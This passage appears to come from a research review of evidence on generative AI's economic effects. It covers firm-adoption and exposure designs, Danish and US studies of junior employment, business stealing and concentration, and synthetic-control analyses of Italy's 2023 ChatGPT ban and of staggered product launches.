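Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not measures only how the adopters changed relative to the others. Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI is broader, because it includes everything that happened to a kind of job after AI arrived, such as hiring freezes at firms that had bought no AI but expected to need fewer people soon. If employers everywhere stopped hiring for exposed jobs in anticipation of AI, the exposure comparison would correctly show a large effect and the adoption comparison would correctly show none.

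Exposure also predicts use only weakly. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares an exposure score with workers' self-reported AI use in 333 occupations in 2024. The rank correlation is 0.28.

### How the choice to adopt biases the comparison

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do already differed from those that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared 10,433 American adopters with about 271,000 other firms. The adopters had 546 employees on average, and the others had 108. About 24% of adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of the others. Junior staff at adopters were also twice as likely to work in occupations highly exposed to AI.

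Individual users differ from non-users too. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but the whole premium existed before chatbots did. Economists made a similar discovery about computers. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned more, and John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 that people who used a pencil at work also earned more.

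Difference-in-differences removes gaps like these as long as they stay constant, but it does not remove differences in how firms' employment would have changed without AI. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% at every firm that adopts it. If the adopters are thriving firms whose junior employment would otherwise have grown six percentage points more than other firms', the comparison shows a fall of about 4%. If they are struggling firms that buy AI as part of a cost-cutting plan, and would have cut junior employment by six points more than other firms anyway, it shows a fall of about 16%.

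Firms also tend to adopt AI together with other technology. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across US sectors, the share of firms using AI in 2017 had a 0.92 correlation with the share using cloud computing. Comparing sectors therefore can't separate the effects of AI from those of digital technology in general. The same paper tests whether occupations that consist mostly of carrying out tasks, rather than evaluating work, shrank more in industries that adopted AI early. The estimated gap was about as large in 2016–2019, before generative AI, as afterwards.

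Remote work is a particular problem for studies of junior staff. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) presents it as one reason firms adopt generative AI, and Lambert and Schindler found that firms with more remote jobs later hired a smaller proportion of juniors. A firm that went remote in 2021 might therefore have adopted AI and hired a smaller proportion of juniors even if AI had no effect on its hiring.

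### Using exposure as an instrument for adoption

One response is to find an instrument, something that makes firms more likely to adopt AI but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Economists use instruments to isolate the part of adoption that doesn't reflect a firm's own plans and prospects. One candidate is how exposed a firm's jobs were to AI before ChatGPT's release, since a firm with many bookkeepers has more use for a language model than one with many plumbers. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes this design for Canadian firms, but so far it has been run only on synthetic data.

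In this invented example, firms fall into two groups according to the jobs they had in 2021:

| | More exposed firms | Less exposed firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that adopted AI | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Change in junior employment | −5% | −2% | −3 points |

The estimate is the gap in the outcome divided by the gap in adoption, which economists call the Wald ratio:

W = (Y_more − Y_less) / (P_more − P_less) = −3 / 0.30 = −10

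Here Y is the average change in junior employment and P is the share of firms that adopted. Higher exposure led 30 more firms in every 100 to adopt. If exposure affected junior employment only by leading those 30 firms to adopt, they account for the entire three-point gap in the average, so they lost an average of about 10% of their junior staff. This estimate applies to firms that adopted because of their higher exposure. The effect may have been different for firms that would have adopted with any workforce.

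The ratio is reliable only if several assumptions hold. The first is parallel trends, and exposure scores have a poor record of satisfying it. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* reports that highly exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when office work moved home. Leaving out those two years changed the estimated effect after 2022 from negative to indistinguishable from zero.

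Exposure must also affect the outcome only through the adoption of AI, which is called the exclusion restriction. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. In a sample of 5,762 workers, exposure to generative AI predicted the use of three other kinds of workplace software, most strongly tools for sharing information. Hiring freezes in anticipation of AI would also violate the restriction. If an exposed firm stopped hiring without adopting AI, the gap in employment would widen, and the ratio would include that firm's lost jobs in the estimated effect on adopters.

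Finally, the adoption gap has to be large, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If remote work caused one of the three points in the example, the true effect was −6.7% instead of −10%. If the adoption gap had been only five points, the same one-point error would have shifted the estimate by 20 percentage points.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used a similar ratio to estimate how cheaply AI replaces freelancers. Stevens works for Ramp, an expense-management company, and could see what its customers paid to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and to OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2025, the firms that had depended most on freelancers before ChatGPT had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent firms, and had raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points. Stevens concluded that three cents of AI spending replaced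 a dollar of freelance work. (The rounded figures imply about five cents.)

This assumes that AI caused the whole 15-point drop. But Stevens identified the most dependent firms by their spending in a single quarter of 2022. Many of them were probably in the middle of an unusually large freelance project, and their spending would have fallen back anyway. Stevens also reports a possible difference in trend before ChatGPT's release.

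### Denmark: widespread use and no visible effect on pay or jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard had an unusual advantage because Statistics Denmark can send a survey to any resident's official digital mailbox and link the answers to tax records. In late 2024 they received about 25,000 responses from workers at 7,000 workplaces. Each respondent worked in one of 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks, customer support specialists and teachers. The linked records include each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

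Chatbots were already common in these jobs. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and only 6% said their employer prohibited it. About 40% of workers had tried a chatbot at work even when their employer did nothing, compared with 93% when the employer combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot.

Within an occupation, firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in employers' encouragement of AI use, so two similar accounting firms often had different policies. Selection is therefore less of a concern than in the American data, though unrecorded differences between firms could still bias the comparison.

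Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users before and after November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. It was also the same in occupations where workers negotiate pay individually and those where unions negotiate it centrally. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

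By December 2024, chatbot users did differ from non-users in one outcome. They had shifted more of their working time into a new occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job. This suggests that the method can detect a change when there is one. The direction of causation is uncertain, because chatbots may help people enter a new occupation, or people new to an occupation may have more questions to ask chatbots.

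#### Young workers at Danish workplaces

The number of young people in several occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the surveyed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an extra change of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share.

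From this they calculated the most that adoption could explain. Workplaces that encouraged AI use made up 43% of the total. If the share of young workers at each had fallen by 0.33 points, the largest decline consistent with the data, the overall share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. That is just under a quarter of the actual decline, and the best estimate of adoption's effect is close to zero. The calculation assumes, however, that AI did not affect hiring at workplaces that hadn't encouraged its use.

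Many staff also used AI in workplaces that did not encourage it. Encouragement by itself raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot from about 40% to 76%. If encouragement affected total hours only by getting more people to use chatbots, dividing the 2% limit on its effect by this 36-point increase (the Wald ratio) gives a limit of about 6% on the effect of moving an entire workplace from no use to use.

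Humlum and Vestergaard sampled people who held one of the 11 jobs in mid-2024. This excluded anyone who had already left such a job, which matters for questions about replacement. To compensate, they used the tax records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, and found that these people had not lost hours either. No record covers people who applied for a first job and didn't get one.

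The labor share can fall even when pay stays flat. If a firm with a 60% labor share produces 3% more with the same wage bill, its labor share falls to about 58.3% without any job losses or pay cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether this happened because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Workers did report producing more or better work, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Among 26,104 people elsewhere in Europe who used a computer at work, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that some of their tasks had disappeared, and 10 points more likely to say they had gained new ones.

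### The United States: fewer junior staff at adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger reached a very different result, which they updated in May 2026. They used LinkedIn profiles covering about 65 million American workers from 2015 to early 2025 and almost 200 million job advertisements. They count a firm as an adopter if it ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. A keyword search found about 600,000 advertisements that mentioned generative AI, and a language model classified 132,000 of them as advertisements for integrators. The 3.7% of firms that had posted one held 16% of the jobs in the data.

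Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved together from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than at other firms, as it had since 2015. The junior decline was concentrated in occupations highly exposed to AI. It also appeared when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm in the same quarter.

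Slower hiring accounts for most of the decline, as in the American payroll data. The adopters hired about four fewer junior workers per quarter than expected. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% reduction, but they divide by about five hires, roughly the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, around half of them juniors, so their reduction was closer to 25%.

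The job advertisements offer some direct evidence that AI was taking over tasks. After ChatGPT's launch, tasks that language models can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, relative to other firms', but not in those for senior jobs. The estimate for junior jobs was only marginally significant.

#### A decline that started before most firms adopted

The timing is the least convincing part of the American result. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. From September 2021, when the advertisements begin, to the end of 2022, only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator job, or roughly 500 in total. By this measure, about 95% of the adopters had therefore not yet adopted AI when their junior employment started falling.

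Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms saw ChatGPT, expected to need fewer beginners and stopped hiring them early, because that is cheaper than firing them later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors did rise steeply from late 2022. Staff may also have used chatbots long before their employer advertised for a specialist. But a shock unrelated to AI that hit large, office-based firms in early 2023 would have produced the same timing.

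A separate event study tracks junior employment before and after each firm's first integrator advertisement. Junior employment was steady for the eight quarters before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that AI caused the decline, because firms adopted AI at different times and a single shock in 2023 would not produce declines that follow each firm's own adoption date.

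But the two analyses are hard to reconcile. The first shows a 9% decline across all eventual adopters by mid-2024. At that point, more than a third of them had not posted an integrator job, and most of the others had done so within the previous eighteen months. If the decline did not begin until two quarters after each firm's advertisement and took two years to reach 8%, the average decline across the group should still have been small. Either many firms cut junior hiring well before they advertised, which the event study does not show, or something else contributed to the 9%.

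Hosseini and Lichtinger tested interest rates as a rival cause. They found that junior employment responded no more strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy at adopters than at other firms between 2015 and 2021. This is evidence against the interest rate explanation, but it is not conclusive because rates never rose as fast in those years as they did in 2022. They also allowed junior and senior employment to follow different paths in each industry, which should account for much of the effect of the technology hiring boom ending. Neither check accounts for remote work, which differs between firms in the same industry and seems to affect juniors most.

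### Why the two studies might disagree

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Denmark | United States |
| What counts as adoption | Employer encourages staff to use chatbots | Firm advertises for someone to integrate generative AI |
| How common it is | 43% of workplaces with the 11 occupations | 3.7% of firms |
| Who counts as a beginner | Workers aged 22–25 | Workers in entry-level and junior positions |
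| Effect on beginners | None detected | About 9% fewer |
| Outcomes end | December 2024 | March 2025 |

The difference between the American and Danish results is unlikely to be due to chance. A 9% fall in the number of young workers, with total employment unchanged, would lower an 8% share by about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the largest change consistent with the Danish data. The timing of the studies also explains little, since the American gap had already reached 9% by mid-2024. Both studies end before AI agents came into wide use, so neither measures the effects of agents since then.

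The measures of adoption differ much more. A Danish employer can count as an adopter by telling staff that chatbots are welcome, which mostly helps people with work they already do. An American firm has to recruit a specialist to count as one, which suggests that it wants to redesign or automate the work. The two measures may reflect the difference that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between use that automates tasks and use that complements workers. But Danish workplaces that combined encouragement with company chatbots and training showed no effect on young workers either, though perhaps even those workplaces had not automated much by 2024.

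The American measure is also more selective. Any employer can encourage chatbot use, but the firms that recruit AI specialists are mostly large, and many are in technology, finance or professional services, industries that changed in several other ways after 2022. The difference in measurement could therefore mean either that deeper adoption has a larger effect or that comparing deep adopters with other firms is less fair.

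National differences are a less likely explanation for why the Danish and US results differ, because Denmark resembles the United States in how widely workers use chatbots and how easily employers can hire and fire. But Denmark has no technology industry comparable to the American one, and the boom and bust in American tech hiring could explain part of the US result.

Misclassification may make the American estimate too small. Many of the 271,000 firms that did not advertise for an integrator must have staff who use chatbots, which Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption. If that use also reduces junior hiring, the comparison group has lost jobs to AI as well, and the true effect is larger than 9%.

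### When workers at other firms bear the cost

Competition can hide an effect of AI even if researchers measure adoption perfectly and firms adopt at random. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a year, and each unit takes one worker. One firm adopts AI and needs 0.8 workers per unit. It lowers its price and takes 11 sales from its rival. The adopter now sells 111 units with about 89 workers, while the rival sells 89 units with 89 workers.

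Both firms have lost 11% of their jobs, all because of AI, but comparing them gives an effect of zero. If the adopter had taken 25 customers from its rival, it would have kept all 100 of its workers while the rival lost 25, and adoption would have seemed to protect jobs. Economists call it business stealing when a firm takes customers from its rivals in this way. Agyekum lists business stealing as a hypothesis to test, and predicts that an industry will gain less than its adopters do.

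Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers have been small in Denmark. Their best evidence is that the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy, whereas business stealing of the kind in the example would have reduced that share. They also calculated from an economic model that adopters can affect other firms' workers only if the adopters' own outcomes change. That calculation is less persuasive because it assumes that workers move between firms and that total employment in the occupation stays the same, which is what needs to be shown.

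The decline among young Danes remains unexplained. It happened both at workplaces that encouraged AI use and at those that did not. This pattern is consistent with AI having no effect, but also with AI making all employers cautious about hiring beginners, or with adopters taking business from other firms.

### Whether AI made firms large

Business stealing also matters for market concentration. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier generation of AI, mainly machine learning, at publicly traded American companies from 2010 to 2018. They used résumés and job advertisements to measure each company's investment in AI as the share of its employees with AI skills. That share grew more than sevenfold over the period.

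Babina and colleagues found that companies that invested more in AI grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with about 20% more sales, 18% more employment and 22% higher market value over eight years. The growth came from new products, as shown by additional trademarks and product patents. Sales per worker did not increase, so there was little sign that these companies were replacing people with AI.

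AI investment was much more strongly associated with growth at companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This is likely because large companies have more data, which machine learning depended on. If the superstar explanation is right, this concentration could lower the national labor share even though employment rose at the companies that invested in AI.

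Large companies could also afford more AI, and investment rose most at companies that began the period with more employees and cash. To separate the effect of AI investment on growth from the effect of company size on AI investment, Babina and colleagues first checked the timing. The companies that invested had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment.

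Babina and colleagues then used companies' old recruiting ties as an instrument for AI investment. Some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, before AI had much commercial value. When demand for AI specialists took off after 2012, those companies could hire them more easily. The AI investment predicted by these ties was also followed by faster growth. The instrument would be invalid if the same universities supplied other valuable talent, but the result held after the researchers accounted for the universities' overall rankings and their general strength in computer science.

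The evidence that AI investment helped companies grow in the 2010s is fairly good. The evidence that it made industries more concentrated is weaker, because it rests on a correlation across industries, and something else, such as a new online marketplace, could raise both AI investment and concentration. The most plausible account is that large firms bought more AI and then gained more from it.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used European survey data extending to 2024, covering about 12,000 firms outside the financial sector. Weighted by output, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI or big data analytics, compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49. The economists used the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrument for each European firm's adoption. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4% without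 reducing employment, and that the gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms.

The American adoption rate is a questionable instrument. If demand for a product grew on both sides of the Atlantic, firms in that industry would have had more money for AI and higher productivity, even if neither AI adoption nor productivity affected the other. The survey question also covers older tools such as robotic process automation, and four of the six survey years were 2022 or earlier, so the result is as much evidence about ordinary business analytics as about generative AI.

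Taken at face value, the estimates imply a productivity advantage for large firms of about 0.8% (a 21-point gap in adoption multiplied by a 4% gain in productivity). The true figure would be higher because large adopters gained more than small ones, but it would still be small compared with the productivity differences that already existed between firms.

Generative AI might favor large firms less than earlier machine learning did, because anyone can subscribe to a chatbot without owning data or employing specialists. The Danish survey partly supports this. Large firms were no more likely than small ones to encourage chatbot use, though they were more likely to buy company versions. In the US study, which counts firms as adopters if they recruited a specialist, adopters were five times the size of other firms. Their senior workforce had also been growing faster than other firms' since 2015,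 so much of their advantage predates generative AI. None of these studies measures whether generative AI has raised concentration in an industry or strengthened the dominant online platforms.

### Why finance lacks a comparison group

None of these studies isolates AI's effect on the size of the financial sector, its total profits or its political influence. Aldasoro and colleagues left financial firms out of their survey. Humlum and Vestergaard included financial advisors and found no significant effect on their pay or employment, but this result does not measure the effect on profits at the banks that employ them. Even basic facts about investors' adoption of AI are hard to obtain. *Generative AI and Asset Management* points out that companies' and investors' use of generative AI mostly leaves no observable data.

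It would be hard to find a financial firm that has never used algorithms. Lenders were using statistical credit scores and investment firms were trading by computer decades before ChatGPT, and banks have long used machine learning to detect fraud. When such a firm buys a language model, it adds to the automated systems it already uses. About four in ten Canadian firms in finance and insurance reported using AI in 2026, compared with 19% of all businesses, according to figures that Agyekum cites. But a firm that reports no AI may still buy credit scores or fraud checks from a company that relies on it, so these firms are a doubtful basis for judging what finance would be like without AI.

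Comparing financial firms with firms in other industries doesn't work well either. Bank profits depend on interest rates, which rose sharply the year ChatGPT appeared, and no other industry responds to rates in quite the same way.

Business stealing is also a bigger problem in finance than in most industries, because so much of the work is competing for the same money. Suppose two investment firms each manage $100 billion and charge 1% a year. One starts using AI and attracts $20 billion from the other's clients. Its revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and its rival's falls to $0.8 billion. Comparing the two firms makes AI look very profitable, but the sector's total revenue is still $2 billion.

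Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew faster, in finance as well as in manufacturing and retail. But finance's share of GDP showed no clear upward trend in the 2010s, so the financial firms that invested may have grown largely at the expense of others in the sector. AI could also have kept the sector from shrinking. Comparing financial firms with one another would not reveal either effect. A more credible test would need someone outside the industry, such as a regulator, to deny AI to some institutions or places while leaving it available to others.

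## Access bans and synthetic controls

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and for four weeks nobody in Italy could officially use it, though people in neighbouring countries still could. Workers and firms lost access whether or not they wanted to, so studying the ban avoids the main problem with comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't, which is that the two groups may already have differed in other ways. But only one country had a ban, and no other country is quite like Italy, so it is still hard to know how Italy would have done without the ban.

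### Building a comparison from several places

When an event affects a single place, researchers often compare it with a synthetic control, a weighted average of places that the event did not affect. As Abadie explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021), such a combination often resembles the affected place better than any one of its parts does. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. If place 1 is the affected one, its estimated counterfactual in period t is

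Ŷ₁ₜ = w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + …

The researcher picks the weights so that, before the event, this average matches place 1 as closely as possible in the outcome and often in other characteristics such as income. The weights then stay fixed, and the estimated effect in each later period is the gap Y₁ₜ − Ŷ₁ₜ.

In a hypothetical example, country A blocks a chatbot in April, and countries B and C do not. The figures are an index of software output per developer.

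| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blocks the chatbot in April) | 62 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Synthetic A (0.4 × B + 0.6 × C) | 62 | 64 | 65 | 67 |

B produces much less than A, and C produces more, but a mixture of 40% B and 60% C matches A's figures exactly for the first three months. In April the mixture is at 67 and A is at 61, so the estimated effect of the ban is −6. A simple before-and-after comparison would give −4.

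The match before April counts as evidence because the same weights had to fit all three months. But with twenty countries to choose from and only three months to match, some mixture would probably fit by luck, so researchers want a long record from before the event. The estimates can also depend on the software. In some simulations in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), accuracy differed between the default settings of R and Stata, two common statistics programs.

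A gap of −6 is weak evidence of an effect if gaps that large also appear in countries without a ban. To check this, researchers run a placebo test on every unaffected country. They pretend that it had the ban, build a synthetic control for it from the other unaffected countries, and record the gap. Synthetic controls fit some countries poorly even before the event, so researchers usually divide the error after the event by the error before it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses this ratio to judge how a US law and the closure of a website affected the production of sexual deepfakes.

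If the ban had no effect, A would still have the largest ratio among twenty countries about one time in twenty by chance. Among three countries, it would have the largest ratio one time in three, so the invented example could never provide convincing evidence, however large the gap.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI found that a fault had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that no press report had hinted at a ban beforehand, so nobody had time to prepare. Service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and let people object to the use of their data in training. The authority was worried about privacy, not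 jobs, so other economic changes are unlikely to have caused the ban.

#### Did developers' output halve?

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The study followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used difference-in-differences to compare the 1,786 Italians with users in Austria and France.

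"Output" here means the chance that a user released a version of some software on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%, or by about half. The margin of error for that fall runs from roughly 10% to roughly 90%. The sample had fewer than a thousand such Italians, so the effect amounts to about a dozen fewer people releasing software each day. Kreitmeir and Raschky also estimated effects on total activity and on two broader measures of output, and repeated all four estimates for users without a listed organisation. None of these seven other estimates was statistically significant.

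They did use a synthetic control to measure attempts to get around the ban. Their version models how countries' figures move together, and they used it to estimate from other EU countries what Italians would have done without the ban. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block connections to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

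Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost output because they spent time trying to regain access to ChatGPT. If so, the drop measures the disruption caused by the sudden ban more than the earlier benefit of using ChatGPT.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They had data on more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day, though only marginally significantly, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The pattern did not appear when the economists pretended the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter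 2022.

One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in early 2023 and beginners could not tell. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so this result is probably weak evidence about them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages during the ban, although that estimate was only marginally significant.

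| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered by the main result | Two working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Measure of output | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes and proposed changes each week |
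| Overall result | About 50% lower, for users with an organisation | No significant change | 6.4% lower |
| Users affected most | Older accounts | Newer accounts, which did more | Newest accounts, which did less |

Bonabi and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that four days are too short to capture how software projects develop. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their estimate for the first week alone is a fall of 8%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's later estimate for almost the same days is a rise of 3%, with a margin of error from −4% to +9%.

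The measures probably matter too, since a developer who makes three code changes instead of five still counts as active that day. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count actions. The two teams also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is about half of their sample and includes people who had used GitHub for six years.

*Beyond Code* has the most persuasive design of the three, because output fell when access ended and recovered when access returned. But its weekly estimates show that Italian output had also fallen before the ban, by about 5% relative to the comparison countries between the first and second four weeks of the study. No single earlier week differed significantly from the last week before the ban, so the usual check for parallel trends did not detect this earlier fall. Measured against only the four weeks just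 before the ban, the fall during the ban is about 4%.

Most of that fall came in the first and last weeks. The last week included Tuesday 25 April 2023, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but this would not account for people who also took the Monday off.

Workarounds push the estimate the other way, because Italians who kept using ChatGPT make the ban look less harmful than a complete loss of access. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this by looking at the first week alone, assuming that few people had VPNs yet, and got a similar result. But judging by the search data, interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. Some developers could also switch to other AI tools. GitHub's Copilot was still available, as was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

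A loss of a few percent seems the most plausible reading of the three papers, though it is hard to rule out that there was no effect. The 50% figure is not a good guide to how much Italian developers depended on ChatGPT.

#### Share prices and financial analysts

Share prices react to what investors expect, so in principle they could reveal long-run effects that four weeks of output cannot. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. They treated the information industry and professional services as highly exposed to AI and left out finance, because European banks were in turmoil that spring. During the ban, shares in exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than expected from the other groups.

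Slightly less than half of this estimate comes from Italy. Exposed Italian firms returned about 4% less than other Italian firms, while exposed firms elsewhere returned 4.7% more than other firms there. The estimate therefore assumes that exposed Italian firms would have had the same relative gain without the ban.

A 9% loss is also far too large to come from losing ChatGPT for one month. If a company's shares are worth fifteen years of its profits, losing a whole month's profit would lower their value by about 0.6%. Either investors expected something longer, such as years of strict regulation, or the shares fell for another reason.

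If the ban caused the fall, one would expect at least a partial rebound when ChatGPT returned, but Bertomeu and colleagues saw none in the following two months. They suggest that investors stayed worried about regulation. A problem specific to a few large Italian companies could also explain the pattern, since large companies count for more in the calculation. The economists also found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

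Their evidence on financial analysts is stronger. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firms, so any change in a firm's prospects affected both groups. During the ban, analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast for a firm in a given month. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that analysts in Italy used AI less, as measured by software that detects AI-written text, and that forecasts became less accurate. The ban therefore seems to have reduced AI use in at least one profession, despite the workarounds.

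Italy's ban on ChatGPT may also have reduced how much people wrote online. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. They concluded that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices.

#### Too short for the labor share or trust

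A four-week ban can show how much people rely on a tool in the short run, but not what would have happened if the tool had never existed. A firm that had stopped hiring juniors because of ChatGPT would not resume because of a month-long ban, especially if it expected the service to return, as most people did. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few firms had reorganised around it.

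Such a ban would barely change the quarterly labor share. If losing ChatGPT raised the share by half a percentage point during the ban, the quarterly figure would rise by about 0.15 points, because four weeks are less than a third of a quarter. Ordinary revisions to the figure are much larger than that. Trust changes even more slowly, and surveys that could hardly detect an effect of AI on it over four years have no chance of detecting one over four weeks.

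A ban can help show whether people can still take back what they have handed over to AI, which is one part of the theory of gradual disempowerment. Italy went without ChatGPT in April 2023 with little visible disruption. The same ban might be much more disruptive once firms have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Comparing the two would give direct evidence of growing dependence, but another country would have to repeat the ban.

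### Staggered launches

Companies often release a product in some countries before others, which gives researchers something like a ban in reverse. In October 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to a tool that drafts petitions with AI. Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects, drawing on a collection of 1.5 million petitions.

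The tool quickly changed how people wrote. The researchers estimated that more than half of the petitions written with access to it were AI-generated. The median petition became about 54 words, or 49%, longer, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters considered them better written and more persuasive, but they did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within thirty days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India to the comparison gave consistent results.

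This is some of the best evidence of AI changing political expression, because the launch dates did not depend on who wanted to use AI. However, it covers only one tool on one site. Australians could already use ChatGPT, so Corpus and colleagues measured the added effect of a built-in tool on people who already had access to chatbots. Also, if people have limited time for petitions, a better-written petition may draw support away from others without raising the average. The comparison ended after eleven weeks, when Australia got the tool, so it could not measure slower effects.

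A synthetic control can also be built from academic subjects instead of countries. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the number of mathematics papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, with a weighted average of other subjects on the site. The two stayed within 2% of each other every year from 2022 to 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematics had 47,127 entries and its synthetic control had 42,113, a gap of 11.9%. Different choices of comparison subjects and starting years gave gaps between 9.6% and 14.9%.

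Mathematics also had the largest ratio of later to earlier error among the fifteen subjects that the method could match well. The p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, the lowest possible with fifteen subjects. The timing fits the rapid improvement of AI in mathematics. But physicists and computer scientists use AI too, so the 11.9% is only how much mathematics outgrew their fields. If AI had increased submissions by 20% in every subject, the gap would be zero.

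### The shortage of countries without AI

The same problem is much worse for questions about whole societies. Suppose AI has lowered the labor share by two percentage points in the US and by 1.5 points in the mixture of countries that forms a synthetic United States. The estimated effect would be only half a point, which misses three quarters of the true effect. Recovering the rest would require comparison countries that AI has hardly affected.

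Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was unavailable in 2024. China has powerful AI models of its own. Russia has been at war since 2022, Russia and Iran are under heavy sanctions, and North Korea and Eritrea publish few reliable statistics. No combination of these countries seems likely to show how trust in parliament or the labor share would have developed in the United States without AI.

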